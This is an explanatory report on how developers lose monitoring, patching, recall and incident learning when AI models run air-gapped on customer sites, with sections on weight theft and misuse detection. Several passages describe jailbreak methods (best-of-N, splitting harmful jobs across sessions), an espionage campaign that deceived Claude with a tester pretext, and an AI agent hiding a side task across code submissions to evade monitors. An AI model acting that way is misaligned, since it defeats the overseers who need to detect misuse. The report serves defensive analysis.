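# Overseeing AI models that run air-gapped on customer hardware

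## What does it mean to run an AI model air-gapped on a customer's hardware?

An air-gapped computer has no network connection to the outside. Data enters and leaves only on media that someone carries by hand, or through a one-way transfer device. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and the operators of some industrial plants have long air-gapped their most sensitive machines. Since about 2024, some governments have also run large AI models on such machines. Cloud companies now sell similar arrangements to banks, law firms and energy companies that want a model inside their own building.

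Isolation closes many routes of attack and keeps the customer's data on the customer's hardware. It also cuts off the developer, the company that trained the model, from access to it. A developer that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, fix a fault the same day, withdraw a bad version and learn from each failure. On an air-gapped machine, this work goes undone unless someone else does it. How much of it the developer can no longer do depends on how isolated the machine is, and commercial labels are a poor guide to that.

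### What runs on the machine

The core of an AI model is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model's answers are good. There are often hundreds of billions of them, stored in ordinary computer files. At two bytes per weight, 100 billion weights take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who has the files in readable form and enough suitable chips can run the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights to themselves and sell access, while developers of open-weight models post the weights for download.

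Inference is the use of a trained model to get answers. The computer splits the user's prompt into short pieces of text, uses the weights to calculate which piece is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats until the answer is complete. Inference does not change the weights, so a flaw in them does not go away with use. To address it, somebody has to train new weights or change the system around them.

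The safety stack is the set of filters, instructions and monitoring programs around the weights that catch misuse and bad outputs. One filter might check a prompt for a request to help build a weapon before the model processes it, another might check the answer before the user sees it, and a monitoring program might look for patterns across thousands of requests. Some caution also comes from training, and is stored in the weights themselves, so any copy of the weights includes it. The safety stack is separate, so someone has to copy it to the new site, install it and keep it running. A customer with open weights can leave it out, and can also retrain the model to weaken the refusals that the developer trained into it.

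### What a developer does for a model it hosts

Overseeing a running model means monitoring it, patching it, recalling it, and learning from incidents. For a hosted model, all four are possible because every prompt goes to machines the developer controls.

Suppose a user finds a wording that gets past a model's refusals. The monitoring programs flag some odd exchanges, and staff notice the same wording in several accounts. They can add it to a filter within hours and later train new weights that resist it. Because every customer uses the same few copies of the model, the fix reaches all of them at once. If the fault is more serious, the developer can recall the version by sending requests to another model and taking the faulty one off its servers. Staff then keep the exchanges, whichever customer they came from, as test cases for the next model.

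Contracts reserve much of this power for whoever runs the service. Under its May 2026 service terms, Amazon Web Services (AWS) may apply patches and bug fixes, making reasonable efforts to notify customers except in an emergency. It may also use information about how customers use a service to improve that service. AWS may apply automated abuse detection to products built on Bedrock, its service for accessing AI models. It may suspend service to a customer who leaves prohibited content in place for two business days after a warning, and it may end access to a preview product at any time.

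The operator, meaning whoever runs the machines, may not be the developer. Anthropic sells its Claude models through AWS in two ways. AWS operates the inference systems on Bedrock, while on the other service Anthropic operates them and AWS handles log-in and billing, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*. Even an ordinary cloud customer may therefore have a third party between the model and its developer, and what the developer can see and do then depends on what that third party passes on.

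### Hosted models and vendor-run installations

The mildest form of isolation leaves the model on the host's servers and changes only what the host stores. According to claudekit, an unofficial guide to Claude, customers of Claude Platform on AWS can arrange "zero data retention" through an Anthropic account representative. Under such terms, the host does not store prompts and answers after it replies. Filters can still check requests as they pass, and the developer can still patch or withdraw the model, but its staff cannot read the exchanges later. The customer has to trust that the data is deleted. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude on-premises*, cites the technology site The Register, which called a pledge of this kind "a promise rather than a technical barrier".

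In a vendor-run installation, the vendor runs the machines inside the customer's building. AWS launched its version, AI Factories, in December 2025, and Amazon compared it to a private AWS Region (a Region is a group of data centres that serves one part of the world). A year later, AWS began adding closed models from leading developers. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026) announced Claude on 2 December, and Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reported the next day that OpenAI's models were coming to the same product. AWS now lists both on its product page, "with inference running entirely within your own data center".

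That makes the installation on-premises but not air-gapped. According to AWS's FAQ, which predates Claude's arrival, an AI Factory connects to a Region of the customer's choice over AWS's own global network. Customers reach it through the usual web console and API endpoints of this "parent Region", where it appears alongside AWS's other data centres. Training and inference stay on site unless the customer chooses to use a service in the Region, such as storage. Prompts and answers can therefore stay inside the building, but the management link, the connection for administering the machines, runs out of it. Only AWS personnel may operate the infrastructure, though a customer can negotiate rules on their nationality or security clearance.

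Some of AWS's own wording makes it unclear whether AI Factories are cut off from outside networks. At the launch, AWS (2025) promised "complete separation and operating independence" and, in the same sentence, integration with its broader services. In a post on AI sovereignty, AWS describes AI Factories as "physically isolated", which is true of the machines, since other customers do not share them, but not of the network. No one has announced that the design changed when Claude was added. Cornelißen found that neither AWS nor Anthropic describes operation with no network at all, and that Anthropic describes the installation as connected to the AWS services a customer already uses.

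The customer does get a barrier against its own supplier. AWS says that Nitro, the hardware and firmware that isolates each customer's work, gives AWS staff no way to log in to the host machines or read their memory. Amazon adds that model providers have no access to customer content. *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Amazon also presents the newest generation, Nitro v7, as one reason Anthropic agreed to let Claude run on customers' sites. According to AWS, the security firm NCC Group validated the Nitro System's design, but Cornelißen, who looked at the December 2026 offer, found no independent test of the promise that operators have no access.

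The developer cannot see what users ask its model, but the machines can still be updated. AWS says Nitro can receive firmware updates and bug fixes while it runs. New Claude models arrive as they appear in AWS's Regions.

Accounts differ on who supplies the hardware. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, wrote that customers provide the "physical data center hardware", but according to Amazon's own announcement, the customer provides space and power, and AWS brings and runs the rest. TechRadar's *Amazon is testing out private on-premises 'AI Factories'* likewise describes Amazon and NVIDIA hardware in the customer's facility. Supplying the hardware doesn't necessarily mean owning it, and the clearest statement about ownership concerns Outposts, an older on-site AWS product. Under the Outposts service terms, AWS keeps all rights in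 the equipment and does not sell, rent or lease it to the customer, who must let AWS staff in to inspect or remove it and must not let anyone tamper with it. AWS supplies AI Factories in the same way, so it very probably owns those machines too, although it prices each AI Factory privately and a contract could provide otherwise.

### Clouds and machines with no way out

A government cloud can still be connected to other networks. AWS runs GovCloud for US agencies and their contractors, and it explains to public-sector customers how programs there can call AI models in its ordinary commercial Regions over a network connection the customer chooses. AWS and Microsoft also run separate clouds for classified work that have no connection to the internet. In May 2024 Microsoft told Bloomberg that it had placed GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in such a cloud for US intelligence agencies. The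 model could process their files but did not learn from them. A cloud like this is a large network with many users and a professional operator. The air gap separates the whole network from the outside, so a fix has to be brought across the gap before anyone can install it.

Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped applies the same idea on a smaller scale, to a set of racks in one customer's data centre. Google designed the product to stay disconnected permanently, so the software that administers the machines runs on the machines themselves and needs no parent region. Gemini, Google's family of closed models, became generally available on it in August 2025. Unlike an AI Factory, it has no management link. A new version of Gemini or a new filter has to come in on physically carried media or through a one-way device, and records of failures have to leave the same way, if the customer allows it.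 Because the weights are a trade secret stored in the customer's building, the developer also relies on hardware protections to keep the customer from copying them.

Customers can run open-weight models without any involvement from the developer. In June 2026 the software company Palantir and the chipmaker NVIDIA began to offer US agencies a system built on Nemotron, NVIDIA's open-weight models. Mitchell (2026), in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, reports that agencies can run customised models on their own infrastructure, train them further on their own data and feedback from live use, and keep ownership of the results, including the weights. Palantir's software handles deployment, isolation and rules on who may use which data, and supports later audits. The agency still has a supplier for these tools, but NVIDIA has no running copy of the model to switch off. After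 a few rounds of retraining, the agency's model may also differ considerably from any that NVIDIA has tested.

NVIDIA argues for this arrangement partly on safety grounds. In Mitchell's summary of the company's view, outside researchers can examine an open model and find weaknesses, bias or unintended behaviour that a single organisation would miss. This scrutiny does add to what is known about the published weights, but outsiders cannot examine a version that an agency has retrained behind its own air gap.

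### Which functions survive

The table compares the five arrangements on the four functions from the developer's perspective. The entries depend on who runs the machines and what connection remains. A contract can strengthen some of them, for example by requiring the customer to keep and share monitoring logs.

| Arrangement | Monitoring | Patching | Recalling | Learning from incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
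| Hosted, no data retained (Claude with zero data retention) | During the request only | Yes, at once | Yes, at once | Weaker: no stored conversations to study |
| Vendor-run on the premises (AWS AI Factories) | No view of content; AWS can watch the machines | Yes, through AWS | Yes, through AWS, while the link holds | Customer reports and general usage data |
| Government cloud off the internet (GPT-4 in Microsoft's classified cloud) | Cleared staff inside only | Yes, after transfer and approval | By the operator inside | Only what secrecy rules let out |
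| Disconnected closed model (Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped) | On-site staff only | Carried in, if the customer accepts it | Needs someone on site | Customer reports only |
| Open weights run by the customer (Nemotron with Palantir) | None | Developer can publish a new version; customer decides | None | Only what the customer volunteers |

The developer loses monitoring first, in the AI Factory, two rows before the management link disappears, because the customer's wish for privacy is enough to end it. Patching and recall last longer because they need only a way to reach the system and a willing operator. The rows also differ in whether the site has an outside network connection and whether its operators answer to the developer, the customer or a third party, two differences that the word "isolated" tends to obscure. A disconnected site with the vendor's engineers on staff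 may get fixes sooner than a connected one whose owner refuses updates.

### Who wants isolation, and why

The oldest motive for running models this way is secrecy. Amazon offers AI Factories to governments for every classification level up to Top Secret. Private firms more often cite the law. Wheatley reports that Akbank, a Turkish bank, has to follow local rules on where it keeps data. Forlex, a Brazilian maker of legal software, told AWS that many law firms keep client data in their own data centres because of their duties of confidentiality. Some buyers also want to avoid sharing the chips with other customers.

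Other customers worry less about who reads their data than about losing access to the model. AWS acknowledges that sovereignty has no uniform definition, but says customers use the word to mean resilience, survivability and independence, among other things. A ministry or a power company may want a model that keeps working if a cable breaks, the supplier changes its terms, or a foreign government forbids the export. Companies also increasingly run open models on their own hardware so that they don't have to trust an AI developer at all, according to Сизов. Customers outside the United States also worry about the CLOUD Act, a US law that can oblige American companies to hand over data they control. Cornelißen notes that AWS and Anthropic's announcements left open the legal question of whether the act applies to data on a machine that AWS says it cannot look into.

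He judges that the AI Factory is much better than the cloud at keeping a customer's data hidden from the provider. But he says it still wouldn't let a customer carry on once the provider is unwilling or forbidden to serve it, and he recommends open weights to customers who need that.

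## What does isolation protect against, and how well has it held?

A customer usually isolates a model to protect its data, its operations or both. The developer of a closed model also wants its weights protected, since they are now held at the customer's site. An air gap helps protect all three, but not equally, and delivering the weights to the site can leave them less safe than they were in the developer's own data centre.

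Many attacks need no network. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with about 30 specialists to list 38 ways of stealing a model, from guessing passwords to bribery, burglary and tampering with equipment before delivery. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against real systems of some kind. Most work just as well against a customer's files or machinery. The table sorts the main ones by what they threaten.

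| What is at risk | Attacks that a working air gap removes | Attacks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's data | Break-ins over the internet; interception of prompts on their way to a cloud; remote access by the vendor's staff | Infected USB drives; employees who copy files; intruders in the building; tampered equipment |
| The customer's operations | Remote sabotage; misuse of a management link; a remote shutdown by the supplier | Infected drives and contractors' laptops; insiders; tampered equipment; bad updates that staff carry in |
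| The developer's weights | Remote theft from that site; outsiders' attempts to copy the model by questioning it | The customer's own staff; thieves; seizure by a government; forgotten backup copies |

A forgotten connection, such as a modem that an engineer installed years ago, brings back everything in the middle column.

### Data theft by USB drive

The best evidence on how well isolation protects data comes from malware that investigators have caught. The security firm ESET (2021) compared every publicly known malware family built to cross an air gap. It counted 17 over 15 years, four of which came to light in the first half of 2020. All 17 were used for espionage, attacked Windows computers, and crossed the gap on USB drives. ESET attributes every one to an "advanced persistent threat", a skilled and well-funded group, often working for a state, that can stay inside a target for years.

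Most of these families relied on an employee who unknowingly carried the malware to the isolated machine on a USB drive. The attackers first infected a connected computer, for example through an email attachment, and the malware copied itself to the drive when the employee plugged it in. Stolen files came back the same way. In a few cases the attack involved no connected computer, and all the evidence pointed to an accomplice on the site. One of the 17, Agent.btz, infected the US Department of Defense in 2008. RAND traces it to a USB device found in a car park on a base in the Middle East.

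About half the malware families could only send data out. Their makers couldn't update the malware or give it new orders once it was inside, so it could only do a fixed job. An air gap therefore limits an intruder in much the same way as it limits the developer, who can't patch software behind it either.

Academic researchers have shown that isolated computers can also leak data through sound, radio signals and other physical effects. ESET found no confirmed case of a real attack that used these methods, and advises defenders to deal with USB drives first. More than three quarters of the malware families it studied used malicious shortcut or auto-start files on USB drives. Microsoft had patched more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handles shortcuts in the preceding decade, but an isolated computer gets such patches only when someone brings them in.

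ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) reports the most recent cases. GoldenJackal, an espionage group that no one has firmly tied to a state, attacked air-gapped machines at a South Asian embassy in Belarus from August 2019, and at a government organisation in an EU country several times between May 2022 and March 2024. It built two separate sets of tools for these attacks in five years, which ESET calls unusual given the skill required. ESET could not establish how the group first got into either organisation.

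These are only the attacks that someone noticed. Several of the 17 families ran for years before anyone exposed them, and according to SecurityWeek, one that dates from 2005 was not publicly described until 2014. Security firms discover new malware largely through reports their products send from customers' machines, and air-gapped machines send none. National security experts also told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public.

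None of this malware was written for AI servers, which mostly run Linux. But the staff who use an isolated model may well work on Windows computers, which also hold the documents they give it. Nothing in the survey suggests that Linux machines are immune; the attackers built tools for the systems their targets used.

### Sabotage, with and without a connection

Stuxnet is the best-known attack on an isolated industrial site. The malware, which became public in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Natanz, where Iran enriches uranium. According to press reports that RAND cites, the attackers set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the plant with a USB device, and they also attacked five of the plant's suppliers. It is unclear whether the mechanic connected the device to the control systems or to an engineer's computer. The air gap did not stop the attack, but it forced the attackers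 to run a human spying operation as well as write the malware.

Any plant that lets outsiders service its equipment is open to the same approach. A contractor's laptop that has been online at another site can bring malware into an isolated network, whether or not the contractor knows it. RAND also lists several cases in which USB sticks or similar devices infected American nuclear power plants. Equipment can also be compromised before it arrives. For decades the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and used it to read the secrets of dozens of countries. Updates can carry malware too. In the SolarWinds attack, malware reached government departments and large companies through a trusted supplier's updates.

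A live connection has its own dangers. Early on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, intruders entered the network that controlled the European KA-SAT service of Viasat, an American satellite internet company. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT network cyber attack overview*, they exploited a badly configured VPN appliance, a device that lets staff log in remotely. They reached the part of the network used to manage customers' modems and sent genuine management commands to a large number of modems at once, overwriting key data in their memory. Tens of thousands of modems dropped off the network, many within about 45 minutes.

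Aerospace America reports that a Johns Hopkins University laboratory and the security researcher Ruben Santamarta each investigated the attack and agreed with Viasat about the point of entry. Beyond households, more than 5,800 wind turbines in Germany lost remote access and monitoring, according to The Stack's *Viasat attack caused by misconfigured VPN*.

The intruders had reached a part of the network from which a valid command would run on every modem, so they did not have to tamper with an update. Skylogic, a Eutelsat subsidiary, operated that part of the network for Viasat. Viasat found no sign that the intruders had altered its software, misused its normal process for distributing it, or read customers' data. The government customers whom Viasat managed directly on the same satellite were unaffected.

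Viasat also used the link afterwards to repair some modems with over-the-air updates. It shipped nearly 30,000 replacements where that was quicker, although a factory reset could have restored the old modems.

AI models can often run air-gapped, unlike the modems of Viasat's customers, which are useless without a satellite connection. An intruder who took over a management link like the one in AWS's AI Factories might be able to stop many customers' models at once. Barriers that keep the vendor's staff from reading prompts would not necessarily prevent this, because an intruder can stop a machine without reading what is on it. If the sites are air-gapped, the intruder has to get into each one separately or find something that people will carry into all of them.

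### How many isolated networks are really isolated?

Even classified networks have gaps in their isolation, so air gaps need regular testing. Many classified networks in the United States run automatic tests in which software inside the network tries to reach the internet. One expert told RAND that unintended communications occurred about 300 times a year on such networks. That figure comes from one person, with no breakdown by network, and an unintended communication is not the same as a break-in.

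Industrial plants are much further from isolation. *Launched* (2026) reports what Dragos, a security firm that specialises in the computers that run physical processes (OT), found at its customers' sites. Dragos found poor segmentation, meaning weak separation between the plant's network and the company's office network, in 81% of its assessments. It found adequate monitoring of the plant's network in only 46%. Of all the incidents the firm has worked on, 73% involved compromised log-ins for a VPN or a jump host, the intermediate machine through which outside staff reach a plant's systems.

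The typical plant may be worse off than Dragos's customers. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* says that less than 10% of OT networks worldwide have any network monitoring. A company that monitors nothing will probably not notice a forgotten connection. In 2025, 30% of Dragos's incident cases began with someone suspecting that something was wrong, and in most of those nobody had recorded the data that could have confirmed an attack.

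The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, surveyed more than 330 industrial security professionals (*New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap*, 2025). In its *SANS 2025 State of ICS/OT Security Survey* (2025), 22% of organisations reported an incident in the past year, and unauthorised access from outside accounted for half of all incidents. Much of the exposure dates from 2020, when companies hurriedly opened remote access to keep plants running during the pandemic. SANS says many never replaced these improvised arrangements. Fewer than 15% of organisations had advanced controls on remote access, such as recording each session or approving it as it happens.

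These figures don't show how many plants have no outside connection, and a plant with poor segmentation may never have claimed to be isolated. But the figures do make it unwise to accept an organisation's word that its network is air-gapped. The same applies to an AI installation, particularly once staff have added printers, backup systems and remote support over a few years.

### Is the air gap a myth?

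Agilicus' *Quartered and Drawn* calls the air gap "a fairy tale we tell junior engineers", arguing that companies will always connect their machines because they want data and remote maintenance. Agilicus sells remote-access software, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the description fits what Dragos and SANS found at many factories.

But it conflates two claims. The first is that isolation often fails because people connect networks that were supposed to stay apart, and the second is that isolation doesn't help even where it exists. The plant surveys support the first claim and tend to count against the second. If 73% of incidents involved remote log-ins, most of those attackers used remote access, which a truly isolated plant doesn't have.

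However, the surveys can't show how much isolation helps. If nearly every plant has remote access, then remote access will turn up in most incidents no matter how effective isolation is. A fair test would compare break-ins at isolated and connected sites of the same kind, and would somehow have to account for attacks being harder to detect at isolated sites.

ESET judges that breaking into an air-gapped network takes far more resources than breaking into a connected one, and says that only advanced persistent threat groups have so far built malware for it. Ordinary criminals, who cause much of the trouble on connected networks, are missing from the list of 17. Some of the equipment is cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip that gives its owner remote control of a computer, but somebody has to get the cable into the building and risk arrest.

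The extra cost deters some attackers more than others. RAND notes that a state that has already paid to develop its tools can reuse them for much less, and that a capable adversary can anonymously hire local criminals to do the physical work. A real air gap is therefore good value for a law firm that mainly fears extortion gangs attacking over the internet, but less so for an embassy, whose most likely attackers are willing to pay the extra cost.

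*Air-Gapped* (Nguyen, 2026), a SANS paper, treats isolation as "a control objective rather than a fixed condition" and finds that air gaps still give meaningful protection in some places but fall short in others. Someone therefore has to keep checking for stray connections and controlling what people carry in. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) argues for air-gapped AI on the basis of data sovereignty, security and privacy. The evidence supports the security argument as long as the customer keeps up these checks and controls. ESET researcher Alexis Dorais-Joncas similarly says that an air gap gives extra protection but won't stop attackers from exploiting "outdated systems or poor employee habits".

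### Why delivery can make the weights less safe

Unlike the customer's own data, a model's weights also need protection from the customer, who might take them. A thief who copies a closed model's weights can run it without the safety stack. The developer can't undo the theft, and the thief also gets any dangerous capabilities the model has.

Network isolation protects weights. The files are so large that a slow connection is an obstacle to stealing them. RAND suggests limiting how much data can leave a server that holds them, for example to 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years to leak out. The strictest of RAND's five security levels, SL5, should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. At that level, RAND wants all copies of the weights, except those in production use, kept on a completely isolated network.

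Those limits do little to stop someone from copying the model onto a drive. The thief may not need the full files, since models still work reasonably well with each weight stored in four bits instead of sixteen, which cuts a 200-gigabyte model to about 50 gigabytes.

RAND's isolated network also relies on the model's owner controlling the room. When a developer delivers a closed model to a customer, the customer controls the room. The customer's administrators, cleaners and maintenance contractors can get near the machines, and so can anyone who bribes or impersonates them. RAND warns that someone with physical access to a system can usually get the sensitive information on it, even if the files are encrypted, by planting a device that records the password when a legitimate user next logs in. It cites attackers who posed as overnight janitors at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank and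 used this method to try to steal hundreds of millions of pounds.

Every delivery also adds a copy of the model, and RAND counts poorly guarded extra copies as a separate attack route. The main copy may be well protected while a forgotten backup sits on another disk. RAND's example from outside AI is an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs who kept records on 17.5 million people on a laptop that was stolen. A developer with 50 disconnected customers has 50 more places where this can happen, and it can't search them remotely.

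RAND's recommendations are hard to reconcile with handing weights to a customer. At SL3, meant to stop organised criminals and disloyal employees, no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights, and no third-party service should have access to them. At SL4, meant to stop most operations by state-sponsored groups, third parties should never have access to the weights or the protected machines. Yet RAND also lists on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model, as one of five settings that need protection, so it evidently expected developers to deliver models this way. Hardware that keeps the weights encrypted even while using them would remove some of the conflict. The security firm Irregular notes that RAND strongly recommends this for SL4 and SL5, but in 2024 the versions available for AI chips did not protect against physical attacks.

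Some customers can use force. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint. RAND says its analysis mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal weights in secret, and that companies will find it significantly harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. If the customer is itself a government, the developer has to trust it not to take the weights by force, as well as trusting its physical security.

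In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not currently possible, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argued that operators could build sites at that level with proven technology. The design strictly separates the parts of the system and uses one-way transfer devices called data diodes. It also requires limited connectivity, fixed software and tight control over who may enter. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A customer could build such a site, but a few disconnected racks in an ordinary machine room would meet only the network part of the design.

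The delivery may contain secrets other than the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal the techniques and know-how behind AI systems, and notes that this knowledge is scattered across source code, documentation and people's heads. The software that runs a model on the customer's machines might therefore reveal some of the model developer's methods to anyone who can study it.

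Theft of the weights is mostly not a concern with open-weight models, since anyone can download them. But if a customer retrains the model on its own confidential records, the new weights may contain traces of those records, and a stolen drive becomes the customer's concern.

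## What does the developer stop seeing?

When a model runs air-gapped, its developer can't see the mistakes it makes or any misuse by the customer's own staff. Some of the misuse developers watch for in hosted models, such as strangers opening thousands of accounts, can't happen on an air-gapped one.

### Single requests and longer patterns

The simplest monitoring checks one request at a time. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. A weaker model answers any request they flag. Anthropic said at the launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Such a classifier needs only the current exchange, so it can also run on an isolated machine.

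Classifiers also stop some harmless requests, and an organisation can block or review only a few of those. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) explains that researchers therefore judge a monitor by how much misuse it catches at a set rate of false alarms. At a site that makes 10,000 requests a month, a false-alarm rate of 1% would give staff about 100 harmless requests to review. A developer can study traffic from all its customers to lower that rate, while a single site has far fewer examples.

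Some misuse is visible only across multiple requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. An attacker can also split a harmful job into harmless-looking steps and spread them over several sessions or accounts. *Magnet* (2026) found that splitting a job up made misuse more successful with some models but little different with others, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4.

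To catch misuse that is split across sessions, a monitor has to connect what happens in them. Even then, such misuse often gets through, according to *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025). The paper cites an experiment in which an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps) spread a hidden side task over several code submissions. Monitors that simply saw more history missed it, and only one that tracked the build-up of suspicious signs caught it. An agent could do the same behind an air gap, with no outside attacker involved.

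Stolen credentials are hard to spot because the thief looks like the customer. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use a customer's account, and it works for anyone who has it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used one stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. A hacktivist worked for a month entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. Monitoring was evidently slow to stop these people. An air gap would have kept them out, although an employee inside can still use a colleague's log-in.

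The same report describes a network of fake dating apps on which Claude played about three quarters of the people listed and wrote some 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The model's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed that the operators were deceiving users and charging them for it. Anthropic banned the accounts and passed its findings to other AI labs and to Apple and Google.

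Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. That figure doesn't measure dangerous misuse, because Anthropic enforces many kinds of rules, including limits on which countries may use its models.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group trying to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the break-ins succeeded. Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and decided when to attack and what to steal.

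The attackers told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking a password, each of which looked legitimate on its own. They avoided detection long enough to launch the campaign, but "the sustained nature of the attack" then exposed them. At the peak of the attack, the group made thousands of requests, often several a second, according to Anthropic's corrected summary of the case.

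Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified organisations the group had attacked, and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and added the pattern to its wider safeguards, so what it learned from a few accounts now helps it check everyone's traffic.

This is Anthropic's account of its own monitoring, and the detection came too late for the organisations that the group had already broken into. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no developer would have seen any of it.

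An air-gapped model could not have carried out this campaign, because it has no connection to the targets. But a disloyal employee could use the same method, splitting the work into small, innocent-looking tasks, to get the model to write malware, and then carry the malware out of the building. Only a monitor on the site could connect those tasks.

### The 30-day retention rule

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required that all prompts and answers be stored for 30 days when customers use its most capable models, which it calls "Mythos-class", such as Fable 5. The rule applies on every platform that offers these models. It changed the most for organisations that had arranged zero data retention, because they could no longer have it with the new models.

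Anthropic's reason was that serious misuse is spread over many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples of campaigns that classifiers can detect only by analyzing many stored requests together. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that attackers had stolen business customers' credentials. Vetting the customer doesn't help in such cases because someone else is using the account.

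By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one only through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags it, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. It can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*.

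Many customers still objected. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) pointed out that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements companies had already negotiated, with no way to opt out. TechRadar reported that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its legal and compliance teams reviewed how Anthropic would handle confidential data. According to Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026), privacy rules, including the EU's data protection law, prevented banks, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting the models.

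Other objections were more practical. Customers told Anthropic that adding a supplier that holds sensitive data requires them to notify all their own customers and update contracts. Many work under rules about who may see legally privileged material or drug-safety reports, so they wanted their own staff to review anything the monitoring flagged.

In September, Anthropic partly gave way by offering eligible customers temporary zero retention until they could use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that stores the monitoring records in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

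The temporary exemption is mainly for customers' "own internal business applications", according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Anthropic was evidently willing to do without the history for a while where the users were a known organisation's own staff, as they are at many air-gapped sites. But Anthropic still runs its real-time classifiers on the exempt traffic and can withdraw the exemption if it finds misuse, neither of which it could do from outside an air gap.

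### Rare failures at one site and at a hundred

Monitoring also finds failures that involve no attacker, such as a wrong figure in a summary or an agent that deletes the wrong file. A rare failure may not appear at a single site for years. The numbers that follow are a hypothetical illustration.

Suppose a model fails in a particular way once in 200,000 requests, and a site makes 10,000 requests a month, or 120,000 a year. The chance that the site sees the failure at least once in a year is 1 − (1 − 1/200,000)^120,000, or about 45%. A hundred such sites make a million requests a month, so a team that can see all their records would see the failure after about six days on average.

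This assumes that somebody recognises every failure, which is optimistic because a wrong figure in a fluent summary looks much like a right one. The table also includes the case in which staff recognise only one failure in ten.

| | One site | A hundred sites, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Staff recognise every failure: average wait for the first | 20 months | 6 days |
| Staff recognise every failure: chance of seeing one within a year | 45% | Almost certain |
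| Staff recognise one in ten: average wait for the first | 17 years | 2 months |
| Staff recognise one in ten: chance of seeing one within a year | 6% | Over 99% |

In the second case, the hundred sites have about 60 failures a year and recognise about six. If the sites don't share records, those six will probably occur at six different sites, and each site may dismiss its own as a one-off. A team with all the records would recognise the first after about two months. Ten failures would have happened by then, but the team could prevent most of the other 50 if it had a fix and could deliver it to the sites.

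A year without any failures is also weak evidence that the model is safe. By the statistical "rule of three", if n requests produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce a clean run less than about 5% of the time. After a clean year of 120,000 requests, the site can therefore rule out only rates above about 1 in 40,000, which is five times the real rate in this example. Ruling out rates above 1 in 200,000 would take 600,000 clean requests, which is five years of requests at one site or 18 days across the hundred sites.

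The calculation treats the sites as alike and their failures as independent, but real failures often cluster. A badly scanned form might cause errors every day at one hospital and be used nowhere else. That hospital could find the problem quickly by itself, and records from the other 99 sites would add little. Pooling records also helps less if customers have retrained their models, because each customer is then running a somewhat different model.

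### Who bears the loss

Undetected errors and misuse by insiders harm the customer first and most, so the customer has a reason to look for them. The model might misread a maintenance record, for example, or an employee might use it to search files he has no right to see. Anthropic's business customers told it that they had long monitored their staff for insider risk and wanted help extending this to AI agents.

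When a site never shares what it learns, the loss falls mostly on other people. For example, staff at an isolated site might discover a wording that gets past the model's refusals. They can block it in their own filter and tell no one, which leaves every other user of the model exposed.

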